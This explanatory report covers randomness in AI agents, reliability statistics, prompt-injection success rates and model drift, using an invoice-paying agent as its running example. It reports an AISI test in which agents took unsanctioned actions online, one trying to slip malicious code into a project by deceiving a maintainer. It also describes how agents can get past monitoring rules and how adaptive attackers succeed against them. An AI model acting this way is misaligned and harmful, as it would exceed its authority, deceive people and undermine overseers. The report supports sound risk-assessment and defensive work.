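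Setting the temperature to zero to make an agent's behaviour more consistent can make the agent perform worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. With another model, Devstral-2, the setting made no significant difference.

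### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding did not make those agents repeatable either. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the problems. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six setups at temperature zero and found standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was never smaller than with sampling in the same setup.

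The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited count of significant digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding wipes out the 0.1 as soon as the computer adds it to the huge number.

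A common explanation for why the order of addition changes from one run to the next is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them up in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers it incomplete. Its test program multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result every time. The company also says that generating text with a language model normally involves no operation in which the finishing order matters.

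The lab attributes the variation to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. If the company's invoice shares a batch with three other requests on Monday and forty on Tuesday, the model's scores can differ slightly. No information leaks between customers, and a server that received the same batch again would give exactly the same answers. But customers can't see or control the batch, so they see the output vary without knowing why.

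Such tiny differences change the text only where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, but on another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation has a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on those close to 0 or 1. If a model gives "pay" a probability close to 1 for an invoice, it will therefore treat that invoice the same way each time. Its decision can change on borderline invoices, where a reviewer would most like consistency.

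Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

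To fix this, the lab rewrote the routines that add up long sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement.

The type and number of GPUs can change as well as the batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of these three conditions. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, which round far less, the deviation was zero. On a larger set of problems, over 90% of that model's answers diverged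 at some point with the 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with the 32-bit one. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can adopt either remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the lab's work, for SGLang, a free program for serving models. If a company rents its model, it depends on the supplier to offer such a mode and accept the loss of speed.

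### From one token to a different outcome

A chatbot's choice between "Queens" and "New York City" hardly matters, but in an agent, a similar difference can change which tool the harness calls and therefore what the model reads next.

Bjarnason and colleagues followed one such case, in which an agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and the second a whole directory, so they got different results. The first eventually inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed the task, and the second succeeded.

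The company's own systems add to the variation. A purchase order may have arrived since the last run, a lookup may time out, or the harness may retrieve a different note from the agent's memory. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that differences in tool responses can make an agent take different paths even with deterministic decoding. The model is then receiving different input, but the person who typed the request still sees the same request produce different behaviour.

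Repeated runs of the same task diverge much sooner with some models than with others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes ten runs on each of 100 tasks. With a Llama model, the runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

Different paths can still reach the same result. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, with simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same call. On scales where 1 means identical across runs, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to them scored 0.69. The agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the order of tools was stable, compared with 61.2% where it was not. Variation in the details was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan regards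 it as benign. That may be true when an agent searches for "alice" instead of "Alice", but the details passed to a payment tool include the amount and the account number, and 19 office tasks run on models that are now old provide little evidence about those.

Vague requests made the agents less consistent. The score for details fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on ambiguous ones, a larger effect than the choice of model. "Clear all overdue invoices by Friday" is ambiguous, so the company could reduce the variation by writing clearer instructions.

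A standard calculation shows how errors might build up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all of them right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The figure assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them, and neither assumption is safe.

Errors tend to cluster. If one invoice in a hundred has a layout the agent cannot read, and the agent gets every step wrong on that invoice but none wrong on the others, each step is right 99% of the time and 99% of invoices go through without error. At the other extreme, if no run contained more than one error, half of all runs would contain one. Reliability of 99% per step can therefore mean anything from 50% to 99% for the whole task. The coding experiment offers some evidence of clustering, though across attempts at the same task rather than across steps. In one setup, the agent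 solved a problem in 34.4% of single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them in all five of five attempts. It actually solved 15.5% of them every time, because it found some problems reliably easy.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. A lookup with a mistyped purchase order number returns an error message, and the model may then produce a better query. If the agent or the harness catches nine errors in ten before they do damage, the calculation becomes 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Correction does not work for a payment that has already left the bank, so the company would do better to estimate the reliability of the few irreversible steps separately than to apply one percentage to all fifty.

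### Similar symptoms with other causes

If the agent treats two invoices inconsistently, the cause may be non-determinism or one of three other problems, and each needs a different test.

| Problem | What has changed | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | Nothing in the input | Repeat the identical input many times | Agent pays an invoice on one run and holds it on the next |
| Sensitivity to wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | Repeat each wording many times and compare | Agent pays when the invoice reads "amount due" and holds it for "balance payable" |
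| Drift | The model version, tools, data or users | Rerun old tests and compare with the old results | Agent holds twice as many invoices in June as in March |
| Plain error | Nothing need change | Compare the result with the correct one | Agent reads 1.000,00 as one euro every time |

Running each wording only once cannot separate the first two rows, because the results might have differed even with identical wording. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially changed performance. For agents, *AgentDiff* (2026) compared rewrites that affect the meaning of a request with changes to its presentation. On one set of mathematics problems, disruption from the meaning-related rewrites ran 0.38 steps deeper on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.87). Two other sets showed no clear difference. Operators therefore have little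 basis for assuming that a cosmetic change to an agent's instructions is safe.

### Repeatable but unpredictable

If a supplier removed every source of variation, the model would be repeatable, but nobody could say which phrases would make it fail until somebody tried them. Suppose the model handles all but one in a million phrases correctly, and always approves a change of bank details when it reads one of the exceptions. If the company tests it on 500 invoices with one relevant phrase each, the chance that the test set includes a bad phrase is about 1 in 2,000. Repeating the tests would not improve that chance, because every result would be the same.

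A second model fails at random on one run in a million, whatever phrase the invoice contains. If phrases turn up by chance, the two models cost the company the same on average. With 20,000 invoices a year, each has about a 2% chance of failing in a given year.

The deterministic and random models differ when someone attacks them. A thief with access to the deterministic model can test phrases privately until one works, then send a single invoice, confident of the result. Private testing doesn't help him with the random model, so he has to make his attempts on the company's live system, where somebody may notice them. Real models fall between these two. Some phrases succeed more often than others, so the number of attempts an attacker can make matters.

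Randomness does not by itself make a system unpredictable. If the agent holds 27% of a certain kind of invoice at random, the company cannot say which ones it will hold, but it can predict the reviewers' workload quite accurately. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same result. Predicting its behaviour means being able to say what it will do with an input nobody has tried, and neither the model's weights nor a clean set of test results can establish whether someone can do this.

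Determinism would still be useful for engineering. An engineer could reproduce a failure by rerunning the case. If she edited the instructions and the result changed, she would know the edit was the cause. An auditor could repeat the company's tests and get the same answers. However, determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input to exactly the same system. If the harness inserts today's date into the instructions, resubmitting yesterday's invoice produces a new input. Determinism also would not stop prompt injection, correct a consistently wrong answer, keep the supplier file from changing or prevent the model's supplier from replacing the model.

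### Investigating an incident

Suppose the agent changed a supplier's bank details after reading a particular invoice, and it does so in 1% of runs with that invoice. An engineer who replays the case 20 times has an 82% chance of never reproducing the change. She might conclude that the problem has gone away, or that somebody else changed the record.

She then has trouble confirming a repair. If she adds a warning to the agent's instructions and gets 100 clean runs, the warning may not be the reason, because she would get that result 37% of the time even if the warning had no effect.

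Variation in an agent's behaviour can also cause detection rules to miss an attack. A security team might set an alarm for any account that edits a supplier's bank details and then schedules a payment to that supplier within a minute. The agent could reach the same result without triggering the alarm by scheduling the payment first, or by creating a duplicate supplier record with the thief's account number. Ordinary variation can produce these sequences even if no one designed them to evade the rule. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of first divergences in his tests occurred there. But many of his tasks needed only two or three calls, and such a monitor would raise alarms over harmless differences while missing a payment that went wrong at step 30.

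AI agents used by attackers also vary from run to run. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts such agents with established tools for testing a network's defences, which follow rules and give mostly the same output each time. A defender who has learned to recognise one of these tools by its sequence of actions cannot expect an attacking agent to repeat that sequence.

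Since a rerun may not reproduce the incident, the company needs a record of the original run. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the agent's whole path, because the final answer often hides the point at which variation entered. Together with the versions and settings that a replay requires, a usable log contains

- the complete text that the model received at each step, including instructions, retrieved documents and memory;
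- the versions of the model and the harness, the temperature and other decoding settings, and the seed if there is one;
- the model's raw output and the tool call that the harness extracted from it;
- the exact response of each tool, with the time;
- the checks that the harness ran and their results, along with any retries, timeouts and human approvals;
- every change to the agent's memory or to company records.

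These log entries are hard to collect because they come from the supplier, the harness and several business systems. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties practitioners face.

With a complete log, the company can establish what the agent did without reproducing the run. A replay can help show what the agent would have done under other conditions, such as with a new warning in its instructions. The engineer can feed the recorded tool responses back to the model so that the supplier file looks as it did in the original run. This works until the model makes a request that it did not make originally. The log contains no response to that request, so she needs a simulated version of the tool to continue.

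Even a careful log will be incomplete. A customer cannot record which other requests shared the server's batch. The log also does not show why the model scored the harmful tool call as it did. If the model wrote out its reasoning, that text is part of the record, but Happe and colleagues warn that a model may invent reasons for an action after taking it. They do not measure how often this happens.

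An engineer who has the model's weights can feed the logged text back in and compute how probable each token of the tool call was, to see whether the agent's action was typical or rare. She can then delete one sentence of the invoice at a time and recompute the probability. If deleting a sentence makes the probability drop sharply, that sentence contributed to the change of bank details, though this doesn't show which other sentences would have the same effect.

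## Estimating risk from tests whose results vary

The company's clean test on 500 old invoices is only a sample of the agent's behaviour. The company has to infer from that sample how often the agent will fail on next year's invoices.

### What a clean test supports

Let *p* be the proportion of invoices on which the agent fails. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next, the probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

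(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line holds because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent failed more than 1% of the time, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. The result is therefore consistent with an agent that never fails and with one that fails 100 times in 10,000 tasks. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely the company thought each rate was before the test.

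For the company's 500 invoices, the bound is 0.6%, which would be 120 failures in a year of 20,000 invoices. The old program paid an invoice twice about 25 times a year. To show that the agent fails no more often than that, the company would need about 2,400 runs without a failure. In a test of 300 runs, a single failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

*n* should count independent observations, which may be fewer than the attempts made. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes a prompt injection test with ten attempts at each of 129 simulated browsing scenarios. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.23% per attempt. But attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, the test would contain only 129 observations, and the bound would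 be 2.3%. The right bound is somewhere between these two figures.

A company makes the same mistake if it runs ten invoices 30 times each and treats the results as 300 independent observations. If the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the company has only ten observations, and the true failure rate among invoices could be as high as 26%. Repeated runs show how much the agent's behavior varies on one invoice, but to learn about the year's invoices, the company needs to test many different ones, preferably drawn at random.

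The bound also applies only to work like that in the test. The agent can look more reliable than it is if an engineer picks tidy invoices, a checker overlooks a wrong cost centre or the model recognises the test, and increasing *n* does not correct for any of these.

### Ten runs in 122

When a test does produce failures, the company needs a range around the observed rate. For *x* failures in *n* runs, write *p̂* for *x*/*n*. One standard range, the Wilson interval, contains every true rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed one:

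|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

The square root is the standard deviation that *p̂* would have if *p* were the true rate, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows both how to use the formula and how little it covers. To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had agents running on seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,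 and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval accounts only for chance variation among independent runs of the same kind, and AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to a single sustained line of activity.

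The models also differed a great deal. Only one of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine involved Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to about 7% |

The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times, the figure would probably have been higher, even with every model behaving the same way.

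The 8.2% rate also describes only the test conditions, not ordinary use. To find out the most that the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity. These configurations are not on sale. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. An invoice agent has a different task, different tools and, normally, working filters. The test therefore does not support applying the 8.2% to 20,000 invoices and forecasting 1,640 attacks on outsiders a year. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

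However, one run is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. Before July, a risk assessor might have considered "agent deceives an outsider to finish its task" too far-fetched to include in the list of failure modes. It now belongs on the list, although its likelihood is still unknown.

### Reliability targets

Engineers often state reliability in nines, where 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. The rule of three gives the number of runs without a failure needed to support each target.

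| Target | Failures allowed in 20,000 invoices | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.2, or one in five years | 300,000 |

The company takes fifteen years to process 300,000 invoices. If a person took one minute to check each result, the checking alone would take 5,000 hours.

Researchers at Princeton University have measured how far current agents are from such targets when nobody attacks them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, and ran each task five times. They also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

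- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result by a similar route and at a similar cost;
- robustness, or whether the agent still succeeds after a change of wording, format or tool behaviour;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months in which the models came out, but reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped with failing tools, but many had trouble when someone reworded the request. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule-breaking, which is the most relevant result for a company that pays invoices.

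Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from success, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets the highest consistency score for it. Separate scoring makes sense if an operator can identify such tasks and give them to a person. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. In their view, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% should not score well.

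Four of the same researchers and a colleague proposed the target in a submission to NIST in March 2026. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure, or where failure could be catastrophic, will probably need three to five nines, and that no current agent comes close. The experiments support the claim about current agents, but the target is a judgement, informed by fields such as aviation and nuclear power, about how much failure society should tolerate.

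Five runs per task are too few to show that an agent meets the 99.9% target, but they can easily show that it doesn't. The 26 customer-service tasks give 130 runs in total, and even if all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%. If an agent did succeed 99.9% of the time, the chance of two or more failures in 130 independent runs would be under 1%. The researchers therefore needed little data to find that agents miss the target, while a supplier who claims 99.9% reliability for such work needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

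Some older industries set safety targets that testing alone could never confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through testing would take three billion flight hours without such an error. Engineers can support such a figure by estimating how often each part fails and working out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way, so its operator has to rely much more on counting how many runs fail.

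Whether three nines are enough depends on the kind of failure. The old program made 25 double payments a year, which gave it a reliability of 99.875%, just short of three nines, and the company accepted that. At exactly three nines, the agent could fail 20 times a year. Those failures would cost $8,000 if they were all double payments, and $1.2 million if each one sent $60,000 to a thief. The company needs a separate target for each kind of failure, and it will have the least data on the failures that need the strictest targets.

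### Once or every time

Papers on agents often report results over several runs, and two quite different figures can look alike. One is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. For an agent that gets a task right in 90% of independent runs, five runs give

- at least one success: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%
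- success every time: 0.9⁵ = 59%

A programmer who asks for five drafts and keeps the best one can rely on the higher figure, but the invoice company cannot, because it pays each invoice after a single attempt. An agent advertised in a sales presentation as "99.999% over five runs" may get one invoice in ten wrong.

In an attack, the thief is the one who needs to succeed only once. The company has to resist every attempt.

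### Attackers who try again

Testers usually summarise resistance to prompt injection as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Suppose a thief's invoices succeed 1% of the time. Sending another costs him almost nothing. If each attempt is independent and has the same probability *p*, his chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

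Repeated attempts raised the success rate of attacks in tests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described in its *Technical Blog* in January 2025. CAISI used hidden instructions to try to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet pursue five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to the wrong person to stealing a user's files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25 attempts.

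The increase is large, but smaller than the formula predicts. At a 57% success rate per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts should almost always succeed. The formula overestimates because 57% is an average over goals with very different success rates, and retrying helps an attacker only on goals where the outcome varies from run to run. If half of all goals succeeded on every attempt and half never did, the average would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after 25.

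Tests of later models show a similar shortfall. The table compares CAISI's result with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Anthropic's report on Opus 5. The attacks differed from test to test, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers observed | Source |
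|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed.

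Another of Anthropic's tests shows that an average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 in 2,800. If that rate had applied in every scenario, the attacker would have broken into about nine of them, but it broke into only one. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. A company whose agent resembles the vulnerable case faces a risk about fourteen times the published average, and it couldn't learn this from the average alone.

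### Attackers who learn

The formula's second weakness is that it underestimates the risk by assuming that the thief sends much the same thing each time. A real attacker can study each failure, change the wording and keep whatever works, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first.

CAISI worked with AISI to develop attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while their best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to design it. The model had not changed, so the 11% rate had mainly shown that it resisted known attacks.

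More recent models still show the gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers began with a fixed attack on each task and then let an automated attacker revise it for up to 64 attempts. The fixed attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%.

Applying the formula to the fixed attacks would also have ranked the models in the wrong order. Those attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at a rate of 0.49%, for which the formula gives 27% after 64 attempts. The rate for Sonnet 5 was 2.05%, for which it gives 73%. In the actual test, the attacker succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5, so a company that chose between them using the fixed attacks would have picked the model more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

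Adaptation does not always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports early experiments in which ten adaptive attempts did no better than ten independent repeats of the first. How much an attacker gains from adapting seems to depend on skill, which varies widely. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that got past one defence needed 89 tries on average, with a standard deviation of 426. If every try had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about the same as the average. The much larger standard deviation suggests that many teams needed far fewer than 89 tries and a few needed thousands. The company can't treat 89 tries as its margin of safety, especially since the average leaves out teams that never succeeded.

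An attacker may also succeed against a company's model after practising privately on a different one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too.

The competitors beat every model at least once, but they made about 19,000 attempts per model on average. If each attempt independently had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, that many attempts would still have a 98% chance of beating a model at least once. CAISI notes that the number of successes differed sharply between models, and that difference is more useful to a buyer than the fact that every model was beaten.

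Tests can overstate the danger too. Anthropic describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive because the attacker could practise on the scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt could get them noticed. However, Anthropic trained the attacker for its coding test of Opus 5 against earlier models, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

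Even a very large test with no failures needs careful interpretation when an attacker is involved. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but only for further attacks drawn from the same source, because another attacker might try something this one never did. However, people can read the filter's code and work out what it blocks, which gives them a reason for confidence that does not depend on the number of attacks tested. They can also see that a filter that looks for secrets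 in replies would not stop an agent from changing a bank account.

A low attack success rate may also reflect an agent that does little work. An invoice agent that rejected every invoice, for example, would have an attack success rate of zero. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons an agent can avoid harm: it recognised the attack, it happened to do something else, or it refused the whole task. The paper scores harm, recognition and useful work separately, and reports that agents with safe results often had not recognised the attack. An agent that avoided harm by chance might not avoid it if the attack were worded differently.

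### The dispute over putting a number on risk

The finance director still has no figure for the agent in the "times a year" column. Many organisations avoid giving a number by rating likelihood and impact as low, medium or high and colouring the result green, amber or red. Defenders of numerical estimates object that these ratings also contain guesses, but ones that nobody can check.

Suppose a risk matrix defines "medium" likelihood as a 1% to 10% chance a year and "medium" impact as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000. Two risks with expected losses of $100 and $10,000 a year can then get the same colour. The colours can even rank risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $90,000 has an expected loss of $8,100 a year and rates medium for likelihood, while an 11% chance of losing $11,000 has an expected loss of $1,210 and rates high. A range such as "between one and ten times a year" can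 be as uncertain as a colour, but an organisation can use it in a budget and later incidents can prove it wrong.

Critics of numerical estimates reply that an attack on an agent has no stable probability to estimate. In the browsing tests, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65% once the attacker could adapt. Which figure applies to the company depends on who attacks it and how hard they try. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that non-determinism makes agents fundamentally harder to predict and test than conventional software. They also consider the standard severity score for software flaws insufficient for agents, because a modest weakness in one component can spread through the system and cause serious harm.

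Replacing probabilities with the repeatable ratings that Huang and colleagues propose does not remove the difficulty, because the ratings also leave out what attackers stand to gain and how they adapt. The ratings measure how well an organisation has put certain safeguards in place, which is easier than estimating frequency. Ghosh and colleagues still define risk by likelihood and severity and count successful attacks, but they object to fixed scores for separate components and want repeated adversarial tests of the whole system.

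The critics are right about unconditional forecasts such as "a 3% chance of a successful attack next year", but their case against conditional ones is weaker. Other people can repeat a measurement such as "an attacker with 64 attempts who can see the agent's responses succeeds on 65% of these tasks", even if nobody knows how many such attackers there are. Accidental errors are even easier to forecast, because nobody chooses the company's ordinary invoices to make the agent fail. The error rate on a random sample of those invoices is a reasonable basis for a forecast while the agent and the invoices stay much the same.

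For attacks, the company can often decide without a full forecast. If spending $6,000 a year on phoning suppliers stopped every $60,000 diversion, the calls would pay for themselves once the company expected more than one diversion in ten years. The director therefore only needs to judge whether the expected rate is above or below that.

The director might assume one persistent attacker a year. On goals that required changing a record, the adaptive attacker in the browsing tests had its lowest success rate, 7.9%, against Sonnet 5 and its highest, 91.4%, against Kimi K2. If those rates carried over to invoices, the calls would be worth the money with six of the seven models and not quite worth it with Sonnet 5. With two such attackers a year, they would be worth it with all seven. Browsing tasks are a rough stand-in for invoices, and the number of attackers is a guess. But the director can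 see from the calculation that this number matters, and she can revise it when the company's bank or its own records show more attempts than she assumed. She should also record which model the estimate applies to, because the company will have no test runs on that model's replacement.

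## When models change faster than they can be reviewed

The director's estimate for an agent running on Sonnet 5 stops applying once the supplier replaces Sonnet 5. Other changes, including some the company makes itself, can also make the estimate out of date. How much this matters depends on how long a review takes and how long the reviewed system stays the same.

### What an assessment covers

An assessment of an agent applies to one combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions, data and use, and any of these can change after approval. The supplier's tests usually cover only the model. Ghosh and colleagues argue that safety and security arise from how the model, the software around it, the tools and the data interact, so a company has to look for the remaining risks in the workflow where its agent runs.

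| Part | A change after approval | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier replaces the model, or adjusts it under the same name | Fix a version where the supplier allows it, until that version retires |
| Harness | Engineer adds a sentence to the instructions, or a vendor updates the harness it sells | Control its own code, and delay a vendor's update if the contract allows |
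| Tools | Purchase-order system returns dates in a new format | Detect it by testing, but seldom refuse it |
| Permissions | Administrator grants access for one correction and never removes it | See it and reverse it |
| Data | New suppliers send unfamiliar layouts, or the agent's memory fills with old notes | Measure it, but not prevent all of it |
| Use | Staff start sending the agent expense claims | Find it in the logs and forbid it |

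The resulting drift is sometimes an improvement. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than the previous version. But the company has no reason to assume that an improvement on somebody else's task will carry over to its invoices.

An update can also add a model to software the company has already approved. Suppose the company approved its email program five years ago, and an update adds an assistant that summarises attachments and drafts replies. Hidden text in an invoice now reaches a model before the invoice agent has opened the file, while the asset register still lists an ordinary email program. Practitioners raised this problem at NIST's workshops. Rao and colleagues record, but don't answer, the question of when an AI feature in a commercial product is a small enough change to need no monitoring. The amount of new code is a poor guide to whether a feature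 needs review. An assistant that reads mail from strangers and can send messages deserves a review even if the update adds only one button, while a spelling checker probably doesn't.

### What a customer can see, refuse or delay

In 2026, an OpenAI customer's control over model updates depended on how it accessed the model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*, all Enterprise and Edu workspaces moved automatically to the newest models with GPT-5.5. Customers whose work relied on older models could turn on access to some of them for a limited transition period.

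OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that when GPT-6 arrived, users who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. Choosing a named version is called fixing, or pinning, the version, but it does not always keep the user on that version. A user who reaches a usage limit may continue on another available model, and one subscription switches automatically from GPT-6 Pro to an older model when the weekly allowance runs out. The model can therefore change in the middle of a job even when the supplier has released nothing new.

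A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's notices, lists a 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. The update made answers easier to read, with fewer long lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* notes that the model also lost Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code. OpenAI presented the update as a change of style, and it may have had no effect on security. But a reviewer who compared the model's name on the approval form with the name in the settings would have found no difference, and a harness that expected answers in a particular layout might have misread them.

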